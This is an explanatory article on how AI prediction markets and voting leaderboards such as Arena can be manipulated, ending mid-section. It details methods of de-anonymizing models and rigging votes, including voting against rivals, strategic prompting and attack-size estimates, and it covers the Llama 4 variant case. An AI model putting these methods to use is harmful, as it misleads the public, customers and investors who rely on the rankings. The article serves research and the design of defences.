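# Manipulation of public forecasts and leaderboards about AI, and the defences against it

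## How open platforms produce numbers about AI, and who gains from bending them

Websites compute public forecasts and leaderboards about artificial intelligence (AI) from the actions of many outside participants. Traders buy and sell contracts on future events, forecasters enter probabilities, visitors vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and companies submit their AI models (the trained systems behind chatbots) for testing. Journalists, investors and customers use the results to judge which company is ahead and how fast the technology is moving. Being open lets these sites gather many opinions cheaply, but it also admits people who care more about what the published number is than whether it is accurate. Manipulation means acting on a platform to make its published number differ from what honest participation would produce.

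### Four kinds of platform

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually one dollar, if a stated event happens. A contract with a 70% chance of paying a dollar is worth about 70 cents, so readers take the price as a probability. Polymarket and Kalshi use real money, while Manifold uses play money.

In November 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* showed a 65.5% chance that the AI company would be valued at $1.50–1.75 trillion at its stock-market debut. A trader could buy "yes" on that outcome for 68.3 cents or "no" for 37.3 cents. Because exactly one of the two will pay a dollar, buying "no" at 37.3 cents is equivalent to selling "yes" at 62.7 cents. The displayed 65.5% was the midpoint between 62.7 and 68.3. Total trading in that outcome had reached only $67,976.

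Metaculus is a forecasting site where participants don't bet money. They enter a probability or a range of dates, and the site publishes a median that gives newer forecasts more weight. Once the answer is known, Metaculus grades everyone with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. One of its long-running questions is when a developer will first announce a general AI system, so the published median is a date.

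Arena, called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena before 2026, is the largest leaderboard built from public votes on AI models. In each comparison, called a battle, a visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the names right after the vote and counts only votes cast before the names appear. Arena uses these votes to give each model a score and a rank. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the overall table in late November 2026 with 1527 points.

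Some leaderboards are based on tests, in which an organization gives every model the same questions or tasks, marks the answers and publishes a ranking of the results. The firm Artificial Analysis combines nine such tests into its Intelligence Index, and its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives that model the top score, 59. Outsiders don't vote on these rankings, but the companies that build the models may have seen the questions.

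### From votes to scores

A plain count of wins would flatter a model that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that turns many pairwise votes into one strength per competitor. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

Dividing this probability by the probability that A loses gives exp(a − b), the odds that A wins. These odds depend only on the difference between the two strengths, so adding the same amount to every model's strength doesn't change them. Arena's software searches for the strengths that make the observed votes most probable.

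Arena first used Elo, the chess rating system, which updates a player's rating after each game and gives recent games more weight. It now fits all the models' strengths together, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), from LMSYS, the research group that launched the site, explains that chess players improve and decline, whereas most AI models stay the same, so the order of the votes should not matter. Because the strengths are fitted together, a vote between two other models can change a model's rank, which is useful to anyone rigging votes.

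The raw strengths are small decimals. Arena stretches them to look like chess ratings, a step that Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, call "purely cosmetic". On the resulting scale, 400 points stand for a factor of ten in the odds:

score gap = 400 × log₁₀(P / (1 − P))

*DSArena* (2026), which ranks AI data-science agents on the same kind of scale as Arena, derives odds of 10 to 1 for a 400-point lead, or 10 wins in 11 battles. *RSI Arena* (2026), which also fits its ranking the way Arena does, reports that a 100-point lead means winning 64% of the votes.

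The gaps near the top are much smaller. In March 2026, *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues) reported that Arena's first-ranked model beat the twentieth only 58% of the time. That win rate corresponds to a rating gap of 400 × log₁₀(0.58 / 0.42), or about 56 points. Over nineteen places, the gap averages about three points per place, and a model with a three-point lead should win 50.4% of its battles.

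The top was just as crowded in November. The Chinese technology site IT之家 printed the scores for November 16 to 22 in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), and the formula turns them into win rates:

| Place | Score | Points behind first | Expected win rate of the first-placed model against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1520 | 7 | 51% |
| 10 | 1501 | 26 | 54% |
| 22 | 1488 | 39 | 56% |

Each score carries a margin of error. Gemini 4 Carbon's was ±10 points on 4,262 votes, which is more than its lead over second place. Arena also publishes a "rank spread" for each model, which gives the best and worst places it could hold within the margins of error. Models whose spreads overlap count as tied. Gemini 4 Neon, which the headline on the IT之家 story put third, scored 1513 ± 9 and by this measure could have belonged anywhere from first to tenth or lower.

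Small margins also make ranks easy to change. First and second place were seven points apart. Near an even match, one percentage point of win rate is worth about seven points of score. For a model with 4,262 votes, that is about 43 votes going the other way.

The score measures preference, with some corrections. People like longer and more heavily formatted answers, so Arena's default ranking has adjusted for style since May 2025, as *RSI Arena* notes. The formula also fits closely related models badly. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) found that, in 1.8 million Arena votes, those between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores predict. A customer who relied on the score gap to decide whether to upgrade would therefore underestimate the difference between versions, although correcting for the effect barely changed the order of the leaderboard.

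### Who relies on the numbers

AI companies use their Arena ranks as advertising. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite them when they launch models, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Arena also sells detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses, so part of its revenue comes from companies it ranks. In Angelopoulos's *$100M in eight months*, Arena's chief executive put annualized revenue at $100 million and the total number of votes at more than 82 million.

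The evidence on buyers and investors is less direct. Hays and colleagues cite earlier claims that consumers, investors and technology companies find these rankings credible. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) list users' choice of model, publicity, funding decisions and revenue among the things that a rank affects. Both groups assume this influence rather than measure it, so neither paper is a sound basis for estimating the dollar value of a place in the rankings.

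The press is easier to observe. DoNews, a Chinese technology site, treated the ranking itself as news when Google took the top three places on Arena. Its article, *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (杨, 2026), described two changes of leader in under two months. The scores it reported range from 1509 for Claude Opus 5.5 in September to 1528 for Gemini 4 Carbon at the end of October. By the formula, Gemini 4 Carbon would beat Claude Opus 5.5 in about 53% of battles.

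Reporters use market prices in the same way. In October 2026 Polymarket traders gave Google a 70% chance of having the month's best AI model and Anthropic 23%. 吳's *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (2026) presented Google's lead as a sign of its research achievements. The same month, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026) told investors waiting for a year-end sell-off that they were betting against the crowd.

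Monthly wagers on prediction markets of all kinds grew from $100 million at the start of 2024 to $13 billion by the end of 2025, according to the newsletter that published Kubinec's *Prediction markets*. That article described Google overtaking OpenAI largely through a Kalshi market on the best AI model, as measured by Arena's leaderboard. Its chart showed the market price for a ranking based on votes, so someone could have distorted it by manipulating either the trading or the voting.

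### Who might bend them

Model providers, the companies and groups that build AI models and submit them for ranking, have the most obvious motive. First place brings publicity and perhaps customers. Hays and colleagues assume that providers also value leading among open-weight models (those anyone can download) or among models below a certain price, which would explain why companies enter models with no hope of winning overall. They have the widest choice of methods, too. Providers can enter several versions of the same model, tune one to voters' tastes, train it on test questions, or arrange for votes.

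Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* permits every provider to test multiple variants of a model under anonymous labels before release. A company may do this to learn which variant people prefer, or to pick one that scored well by luck. Whether the testing counts as manipulation depends on the company's purpose, which outsiders usually cannot see.

Traders want a price to move while they hold a position, or want a contract to pay. They can place large orders, trade with themselves to make a market look busy, or try to influence whatever decides the payout. When a leaderboard decides it, people who don't sell AI can gain a financial interest in the rankings. *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (商傳媒, 2026) describes a Kalshi contract on which company's model will top the coding ranking of LiveBench, a published test, at 10 a.m. Eastern time on December 31, 2026.

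Fans and rivals may simply want a favorite to win or a competitor to fall in the rankings. They can influence the results mainly by voting, and Arena invites visitors to vote as many times as they like. But the models are anonymous, so a partisan has to recognize one from its answer before voting for or against it.

Advocates want the public to believe that very powerful AI is close, or that it is far off, and they can cite a date on Metaculus or a price on Polymarket in arguments about regulation or research funding. To shift these numbers, an advocate can enter extreme forecasts and accept a poor score later, or buy contracts and treat the expected loss as a publicity expense. This motive is an inference from how people use the numbers, and the case for it is weaker than the case against providers and traders, who stand to make money.

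In a Sybil attack, one person or group poses as many participants by using multiple accounts. This suits platforms that count each account equally, such as a leaderboard based on votes or a site that publishes a median forecast. It helps less in a prediction market, where a thousand dollars moves the price about as far whether it comes from one account or ten, though the extra accounts can hide who is trading.

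### Error, skewed crowds and private knowledge

An open platform can produce a wrong or odd number without anyone manipulating it. In 2023 LMSYS separated the votes for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and found the older one 49 points ahead, at 1201 against 1152. LMSYS could not explain the gap. Users might have preferred the older version, but that version had also left Arena before newer competitors arrived, and the voters or their prompts might have changed in the meantime.

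Who takes part affects a platform's numbers even when everyone is sincere. Arena's voters are whoever visits the site, and they may not resemble a given business's customers. Kubinec makes a similar point about Polymarket and Kalshi, which advertise heavily to ordinary traders with no special information. In December 2025, Polymarket's prices implied a 36% chance that another company would buy Anthropic by the end of 2026, and a 29% chance for OpenAI. Kubinec thought those figures were hard to reconcile with what the two companies would cost. A skewed group of sincere traders can produce such prices, and removing manipulators would not change them.

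Trading on private knowledge differs from manipulation because it usually makes the published probability more accurate. For example, an employee who knows a release date can push the price toward the truth by buying the matching contract. The traders on the other side lose money and may have good reason to call this unfair. If the employee can also decide the outcome, the trade is no longer clearly distinct from manipulation.

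### Three grades of evidence

Claims about manipulation rest on evidence of very different strength. The best evidence is a record of the problem occurring on a live platform, though it still matters exactly what the record covers. Hays and colleagues describe an earlier test in which researchers entered two identical copies of a model on Arena, and one ranked several places above the other. The test documents a weakness in the live ranking but not a company exploiting it, and the two copies' margins of error overlapped.

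Researchers have shown other attacks in simulation or experiment. Fleisig and colleagues took a public set of more than 100,000 past Arena votes, added as many as 10,000 strategically chosen ones, and raised some models by up to 20 places. This shows that the ranking method allows such manipulation, but not whether an attacker could get that many votes past Arena's live defenses.

The remaining cases are only suspected, because the pattern looks wrong but an innocent explanation is still possible. Late in 2025 a group of traders collected over $10,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by December 13, and others suspected them of having inside information. Kubinec doubted this and asked why anyone with access to OpenAI would risk a job there for a few thousand dollars.

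## Rigged votes on leaderboards that compare unnamed models

Leaderboards like Arena guard against rigged votes mainly by hiding the models' names until after the vote. This works only if voters can't identify the models from their answers.

### Recognizing a model from its answers

The easiest way to identify a chatbot is to ask it. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) reports that the question "Who are you?" revealed the model or its family more than 90% of the time for every model tested. This method is of little use on Arena, which discards votes when an answer mentions a model's name.

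But models also differ in vocabulary, length and formatting, which are much harder to filter. Huang, Nasr and colleagues tested 22 models from the leaderboard. For each prompt, they collected 50 answers from a target model and 50 from the others, then trained a simple statistical classifier on 80% of the answers to tell the two groups apart and tested it on the rest. Guessing would be right half the time. On ordinary English prompts, for the seven models with detailed results, classification was 67% to 78% accurate using only the number of words in an answer, and 92% to 96% accurate using a "bag of words", a count of how often each word appears. With the most revealing type of prompt, bag-of-words accuracy passed 95% for most of the 22 models.

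These figures depend on the classifier having already seen many answers to the prompt on which it was tested. An attacker can arrange this, because voters on Arena write their own prompts and can give the same prompts to the models elsewhere in advance. Without this advantage, simple methods do worse. *InterPol* (Cho and Kim, 2026) tested whether a detector could tell a target model's answer from another model's. A detector using word counts was right between 63% and 89% of the time, depending on the target and the source of the prompts. Cho and Kim attribute the weakness of such methods to models that write alike. Their targets were newer models, but they also tested the detector on prompts it hadn't been trained on, so the drop from 95% doesn't prove that newer models are harder to recognize.

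Fleisig and colleagues got mixed results on prompts from real Arena battles. With open-weight models, they could calculate how likely each model was to produce a given answer. When this method attributed an answer to the target model, it was right more than 80% of the time for nearly all of these models. For three OpenAI models, they could only compare the answer with a fresh one from the same model, and precision fell to 40–50%, where guessing would have given 25%.

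Cho and Kim built a better detector by training a small language model to score how closely an answer resembles the target model's writing. They made the training harder by including answers from a partial imitation of the target. The detector picked the right answer 89% to 100% of the time. Huang, Nasr and colleagues point out that a company can recognize its own model even more easily, by logging everything the model writes and looking for a match. Hiding the names therefore does little to stop a model provider from rigging votes, though it does stop a casual fan.

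### Hundreds of votes, tens of thousands of battles

Once an attacker can recognize the target, the simplest strategy is to vote for it whenever it appears and abstain otherwise. Huang, Nasr and colleagues simulated this on a copy of the leaderboard built from about 1.7 million past votes. They assumed a detector that is right 95% of the time and recalculated the ranking after every 1,000 interactions, counting each prompt the attacker submitted, whether or not a vote followed.

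| Change in the simulated ranking | Votes needed | Interactions needed |
|---|---|---|
| First place down to second | 557 | 35,000 |
| Second place up to first | 696 | 45,000 |
| Fifth place up to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th place up to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

An attacker needs far more interactions than votes because they can't choose which models appear. With 129 models and two in each battle, a given model should appear in about one battle in 65, so 696 votes would take roughly 45,000 interactions. Fleisig and colleagues count about 300 models on the current live version. If Arena chose among them evenly, the target would appear about once in 150 battles, and 696 votes would take more than 100,000 interactions. In practice, Arena shows newly released models more often, which makes them easier to attack.

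To defend against this attack, a website can count interactions as well as votes. At one prompt a minute, one person would need 750 hours to submit 45,000 prompts. The attack therefore calls for software or many people, and both leave traces that an operator can look for.

The 5% error rate also means that most of the attacker's votes will go to the wrong model. Only about 15 of every 1,000 battles will include the target, and a detector that wrongly flags 5% of the other 985 will produce about 49 false alarms. In the two promotions to first place, the reported votes are about 1.5% of interactions, which is the share of battles that include the target, so the counts seem to leave out these mistaken votes. Such votes are spread over many models and should mostly cancel out, but a real attacker would still have to cast them.

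A model that already has many votes also needs more false votes to climb, because each new vote changes its average less. In the simulation, the third-placed model had 77,509 votes and needed 1,668 more to reach first place, while the second-placed model had 20,071 and needed 696. For the same reason, models at the bottom of the table, which had a few thousand votes each, needed on average 30% as many false votes as the leaders to climb a few places.

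### Voting on battles without the target

An attacker doesn't have to waste the 64 out of 65 battles that don't include the target model, because votes between other models also move the target's rank. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) presents a strategy based on this that uses every battle.

An example with three models shows how it works. Suppose an attacker wants to raise model T above model A, and there is also a weaker model B. T has beaten B in 60 of 100 battles, A has beaten B in 62 of 100, and T and A have never met. Arena's formula turns these records into score gaps:

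- T leads B by 400 × log₁₀(60/40), or 70 points.
- A leads B by 400 × log₁₀(62/38), or 85 points.

A is therefore 15 points ahead of T. The attacker waits for battles between A and B and votes for B ten times. A's record against B becomes 62 wins and 48 losses, which puts A only 44 points above B. T is still 70 points above B, so T now leads A by 26 points, although nobody has cast a new vote on T.

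Models on the real leaderboard are connected through many more battles, which reduces the effect. Suppose T and A had also met 100 times, with A winning 51 of those battles. If all three scores were fitted together, the ten false votes would still reverse the order, moving A from 9 points ahead of T to 4 points behind.

Min and colleagues simulated adding rigged votes to about 1.7 million past votes. They tried to promote six models with an average rank of 92, using 20,000 new battles for each. Voting only when the model being promoted appeared raised the models by four places on average, while voting strategically in every battle raised them by about ten. In another test, the model being promoted gained five or six places even though it appeared in none of the new battles.

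The word "vote" means different things in the two sets of simulations. Min and colleagues count every battle the attacker sees as a vote, while Huang, Nasr and colleagues would call it an interaction. Min and colleagues' 20,000 votes should therefore be compared with the other study's 45,000 interactions, not its 696 votes.

That first experiment was largely idealized, since the attacker knew every model's name. When Min and colleagues hid the names in half of the battles, the gain fell from about ten places to between four and six. They also built a smaller, more realistic leaderboard of 25 models and about 23,000 votes, where the attacker had to identify models with a classifier that was right nearly 80% of the time. An attacker who used every battle still raised the target models by three to five places on average, depending on how much the attacker knew about past votes, compared with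 less than two places for one who voted only on the target. The strategy also gained an average of four places when the ranking corrected for the length of answers. This is relevant to Arena's current ranking, which adjusts for style by default, although the two corrections are not the same.

Models near the top were much harder to move. After the same 20,000 battles, the fourth-place model did not move under any strategy, and the fifth-place model gained at most one position. These models had long voting records. The large gains came in the middle of the table, where many models have nearly the same score and a small change in points can move a model several places. Gaining ten places at rank 90 probably has little advertising value, so the largest gains are not the ones Arena should worry about most.

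Cho and Kim have since found a similar advantage from voting against competitors. In their simulations, an attacker who both supported the target and voted against its competitors needed about 70% fewer interactions than one who only supported the target. Their better detector reduced the number of interactions by only 19% compared with earlier detectors. How the attacker votes seems to matter more than small improvements in recognizing models.

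### The Borda count

Fleisig and colleagues trace these weaknesses to the Borda count, a much older voting rule in which each voter ranks all the candidates. With three candidates, each voter's first choice gets three points, the second two and the third one. The candidate with the most points wins. This is equivalent to ordering candidates by how often voters prefer them to an opponent, averaged over all opponents.

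Earlier work cited by Fleisig and colleagues showed that the Bradley-Terry model implicitly follows the same rule. The fitting procedure chooses strengths so that each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If every pair of models has met equally often, a stronger model always has more predicted wins, so the final order is the order of total wins. When some pairs meet more often than others, as they do on Arena, the Bradley-Terry ranking no longer matches the rule exactly.

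A well-known flaw of the Borda count is that supporters of one candidate can help it by ranking its closest rival last. Suppose a first place earns three points, a second place two and a third place one. If five voters prefer B to A to C, and four prefer A to B to C, B wins with 23 points against 22 for A. If the four supporters of A pretend to prefer C to B, B's total drops to 19 and A wins with its 22 points unchanged.

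On a leaderboard, the equivalent is to vote for C when B meets C. Fleisig and colleagues tested much the same rule, in which the attacker votes for the target if it appears and otherwise for the worse model. In their simulation, which added up to 10,000 votes to 100,000 real ones, this raised some of the 55 models by as much as 15 places. The gains of up to 20 places came from a more laborious method, which recalculates the scores to see which vote would help most. But the simpler rule lifted more models into the top five, 15 compared with eight, when each was promoted one at a time.

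Research cited by Fleisig and colleagues documents this kind of strategic voting in Kiribati, which has used the Borda count in elections. Arena is more exposed in one respect, because a visitor can vote repeatedly, whereas a Borda voter fills in one ballot.

### Honest votes on chosen prompts

Fleisig and colleagues also describe an attack they call strategic prompting, which works even if every vote is honest and the voters don't know which model is which. For example, if a model is unusually good in one language, its supporters can write all their prompts in that language and vote for the answer they think is better. The model will win more often than it would on a typical mix of prompts, so its overall score will rise.

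In a simulation by Fleisig and colleagues, adding battles with prompts in a chosen language raised models by up to 15 places, almost as much as strategic voting. One model rose from 33rd to 18th through prompts in Hungarian, and another from 38th to 23rd through prompts in Croatian. As few as 500 added battles changed some ranks. A defender might notice a sudden increase in Hungarian prompts, but the researchers still found gains of up to 14 places when they divided prompts by other traits, such as whether they involved mathematics or creativity.

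These figures are probably too high. The simulation copied existing battles, sometimes thousands of times over, rather than collecting new votes in Hungarian or Croatian, and a language could qualify with only 20 battles. If a model had been lucky in those 20, copying them would multiply the luck along with any real advantage. The simulation also chose each model's best language out of about 40, which makes lucky results more likely. Consistent with this, the paper's statistics show that models tended to gain more when their best language had fewer battles. With fresh prompts, some of the apparent advantage would disappear.

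The mechanism doesn't depend on those numbers, because any average over prompts will change if someone changes the mix of prompts, and Arena lets visitors ask whatever they like. This freedom also makes the attack hard to define, since it may differ from ordinary use only in its purpose. A Hungarian company testing models for its own customers would produce exactly the same votes as a group trying to promote a model that is good at Hungarian.

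### Does a larger leaderboard protect itself?

The number of votes an attacker must rig to shift a ranking grows in proportion to the total number of votes. Fleisig and colleagues varied the size of their dataset from a quarter to twice the original and found that manipulating the same percentage of votes gave about the same gain in rank.

In a simulated ranking based on 100,000 votes, many models could gain two or three places with fewer than 2,000 added votes. Arena's text ranking has more than 5 million votes, or 50 times as many. If the number needed grows in proportion, the same gain would take up to 100,000 added votes, and the larger attacks would take 500,000. That would be a serious obstacle for an individual, but perhaps not for a company with money to spend. Arena's specialized rankings, such as those for coding and search, are close in size to the simulated one, so they should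 be easier to manipulate than the text ranking.

The results from the different simulations are roughly consistent once they are in the same units:

| Simulation | Past votes | Battles the attacker sees | Share of past votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, Nasr and colleagues | 1.7 million | 45,000 | 2.6% | Second place to first |
| Huang, Nasr and colleagues | 1.7 million | 206,000 | 12% | Fifth place to first |
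| Min and colleagues | 1.7 million | 20,000 | 1.2% | About ten places, from an average rank of 92 |
| Fleisig and colleagues | 100,000 | 2,000 | 2% | Two or three places |
| Fleisig and colleagues | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10% | Up to 20 places |

The estimate for 5 million votes is still an extrapolation. Fleisig and colleagues tested no dataset larger than 200,000 votes, and they made the larger datasets by reusing votes from the original one. The leaderboard's total size may also overstate its security, because most of those 5 million votes concern models no longer competing for first place. A new model starts with no votes, and its score depends mainly on the few thousand it has received since.

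For example, Gemini 4 Carbon's lead in late November 2026 was worth about one percentage point of win rate and was based on only 4,262 votes. In evenly matched battles, adding about 87 wins to a record of that size would raise the win rate from 50% to 51%. If the model appeared in one battle out of 150, an attacker would need about 13,000 interactions to find it 87 times, and fewer if Arena was showing the new model more often. This rough estimate ignores false alarms and all of Arena's defenses, but it is much less than 100,000 and applies to the part of the ranking that journalists report. The advantage would fade as the model collected more genuine votes.

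### Rankings that depend on two votes

Even without an attacker, a handful of votes can decide which model ranks first. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, asked how many votes they would have to remove from a leaderboard to change its top model. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential ones and then recalculated the scores in full. The method can miss a fragile ranking, but the full recalculation rules out false alarms.

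Removing two votes from a set of 57,477 Arena votes was enough to move one version of GPT-4 from first place to second and put another version on top. In both votes, the version that moved up had lost to a far weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Such upsets affect scores more than other results do because the Bradley-Terry model adjusts scores according to how surprising a result is. Losing a battle that a model had a 95% chance of winning lowers its score almost twice as much as losing an even battle.

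Other leaderboards varied widely:

| Data | Votes or games removed to change first place | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, human voters | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Arena, AI judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Professional basketball (NBA) | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

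MT-bench was the most robust of the AI rankings. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest this is because it uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges. It also includes only six models, so their scores may be further apart, and the comparison can't distinguish between the two explanations. Replacing people with an AI judge made no consistent difference to robustness.

The two-vote result mainly shows that the two versions of GPT-4 were practically tied, so almost anything could have reversed their order. An outsider couldn't have done it this way, because outsiders can't delete votes and nobody could have known in advance which two would matter. Arena's margins of error would often have shown readers that the top models were nearly tied, but Huang, Shen and colleagues also found cases in which one model was alone in first place even after allowing for those margins, and lost that status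 when they dropped a small fraction of the votes. Near ties give attackers an opportunity, but they also give readers little reason to care which model is first.

*Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) proposes that leaderboards state how many false votes the order of two models can tolerate without changing. If one model leads another by Δ votes, the order can tolerate Δ − 1 forged votes for the other model, but only about half as many flipped votes, because each flip takes a vote from the leader and gives it to the rival. A lead of 100 votes would therefore remain after 99 forged votes or 49 flipped ones. The method's guarantees are somewhat lower because they cover the process that produced the votes and not just the final count. For the first pair of models the paper examined, in a set of 1.8 million Arena votes, the guarantees were 10% and 12% below these limits.

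A guarantee like this doesn't depend on guessing the attacker's strategy, which is an advantage because those strategies have improved quickly. However, it doesn't show whether anyone has forged votes, and someone still has to judge whether 99 forged votes is a lot.

### Has anyone done it?

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of rigged votes changing Arena's live ranking. In January 2025, Huang, Nasr and colleagues included a note in their paper in which Arena said it was not aware of any attempts. Arena is not a neutral source, since its reputation depends on the answer and its current chief executive co-wrote the paper. But it also had the best access to the data, and it had known about the weakness since August 2024.

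An anonymous forum user later claimed to have rigged votes on Arena with a script and made money by betting on the ranking. Arena's team replied that its defenses would have filtered out such votes. Neither side published enough for outsiders to check either account.

All the vote counts in this field come from offline simulations. Fleisig and colleagues avoided the live ranking for ethical reasons, and the other teams also kept their false votes out of it. The closest thing to a live test is a small experiment in which Min and colleagues collected answers from three models through Arena and ran their classifier on them. The classifier recognized between 22 and 30 out of every 30 answers. This confirms that models can be recognized from their real answers on the platform, but the experiment did not test whether Arena would have counted the votes.

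The main uncertainty in applying the simulations to the real site is how many false votes would get past its defenses. The ranking formula is public, and researchers can run it on real votes, so there is little reason to doubt that enough false votes would have roughly the predicted effect. But the simulations leave out everything that happens before a vote reaches the formula, such as bot detection, login requirements and limits on how often someone can vote. If these defenses stop most false votes, an attack could cost many times more than the figures suggest.

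The lack of confirmed cases is only modest evidence that the defenses work. A successful attacker would have reason to keep quiet, and could mix false votes with ordinary ones to avoid detection. When Min and colleagues had their simulated attacker vote normally about 20% of the time, a statistical test that had been good at catching the attack detected it only 20% of the time, while the gain in rank shrank by less than 15%. Strategic prompting would be even harder to confirm, because Arena could examine every vote and find that each was an honest opinion about which answer was better.

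## Private testing, duplicate entries and specially tuned models

A model provider can distort a ranking without casting false votes, because it chooses which models to enter. It can tune a version to please Arena's voters, or enter many versions and publicize the one that scores best.

### The Llama 4 case

On April 5, 2025, Meta released two models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, for anyone to download. Maverick immediately took second place on Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta advertised the result in its announcement, but credited the score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version" of Maverick, which was not the version people could download. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), Meta's materials described the experimental version as "optimized for conversationality".

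Two days after the release, Arena said that Meta had not followed Arena's policy in the way it expected of providers, and should have stated plainly that it had customized the model to suit human preferences (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Arena also published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and added the downloadable version to the site.

The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) noted that the experimental model's answers in Arena battles were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Arena's style correction lowered the model only from second place to fifth, so the correction alone would not have exposed the problem. By April 12, the downloadable Maverick ranked 32nd. The Decoder cautioned that neighboring models' scores often differed only marginally, so a gap of thirty places may exaggerate the difference in quality.

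Meta had not broken an explicit rule. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the entry's name but did not mention that the free model might score differently. A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants". That explanation was little help to software developers who had used the ranking to choose a model. One of them, Simon Willison, called the score "completely worthless to me" because he couldn't use the model that had earned it.

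In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". He said the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. This is the nearest thing to an admission of intent, but LeCun was not a close witness. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he had claimed almost no involvement in Meta's language models since the first Llama, and he was leaving to start his own company. His account does agree on the main point with what Meta had disclosed in small print.

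### The dispute over private testing

Meta had tested other unreleased models on Arena besides the experimental Maverick. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that Arena's practices favored a few large companies, which could test many models in private and publish only the best result. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on Arena, and the study grew out of Cohere's experience there. The study used records of 2 million battles and covered 243 models from 42 providers.

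To find the private entries, Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They attributed 27 private variants on the main leaderboard to Meta and 10 to Google, and found another 16 from Meta on the leaderboard for models that handle images. They found none from academic labs. Models can be wrong about who made them, so these are estimates, but Arena did not dispute the counts in its reply.

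The two sides disagreed about who was allowed to test multiple unreleased variants. Singh and colleagues described an unstated policy for preferred companies. Arena answered that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could enter as many variants as the site had room for. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. But Arena promised that a future version of the policy would "explicitly state" that every provider may test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing version did not. Providers that didn't know they could ask were at a disadvantage, even if Arena would have agreed.

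Private testing also gives a company data. When a provider runs a model on its own servers, it receives every prompt that Arena's visitors send to that model. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant on the site to 19.4% with three. Singh and colleagues estimated the shares of all Arena data from the number of battles each provider's models had fought:

| Provider or group | Estimated share of the data |
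|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
| OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together | 62.8% |
| 83 open-weight models | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open-source models | 8.9% |

The groups overlap, since Meta's models are open-weight. Arena objected that open models accounted for 40.9% of the total, not the 8.8% it thought the paper claimed. This part of the dispute is mostly about labels, because the paper's figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's number. Neither figure changes the share that went to the four large companies.

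Some of that imbalance came from how often Arena showed each model. On their busiest days, single models from OpenAI and Google appeared in as many as 34% of battles, while the startup Reka never exceeded 3.3%. Arena said it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, because visitors prefer this. That policy is reasonable for a website, but it gives the most data to companies that are already ahead.

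Of the prompts submitted to Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025. To measure the benefit of training on Arena data, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, with Arena conversations making up none, 30% or 70% of the examples. They then gave each version the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard, a fixed test drawn from Arena, and had an OpenAI model judge the answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The win rate was 23.5% with no Arena data, 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. The paper's abstract reports the last figure as a 112% increase over the first.

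Arena replied that an AI judge's verdicts on a fixed test are no evidence about human votes on the live site. Arena is right that nobody should read the 112% as a gain on the leaderboard. By its formula, raising a win rate against one opponent from 23.5% to 49.9% is worth about 200 points, five times the gap between first and twenty-second place in November 2026. A leading company already has plenty of conversations to train on, so it would surely gain much less from more of them.

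The experiment suggests that Arena data helps specifically with the kinds of questions people ask on Arena. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the three versions scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the extra Arena data brought no general improvement. A company could fairly reply that learning what people ask helps it make a better product.

Singh and colleagues also complained about retired models. They found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps the score it earned on older prompts, which can distort the ranking if visitors' interests change. In a simulation with four models and prompts that gradually shifted from one kind of task to another, retiring one model halfway through changed the final order. Arena agreed to mark retired models clearly.

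### How much the best of 27 gains

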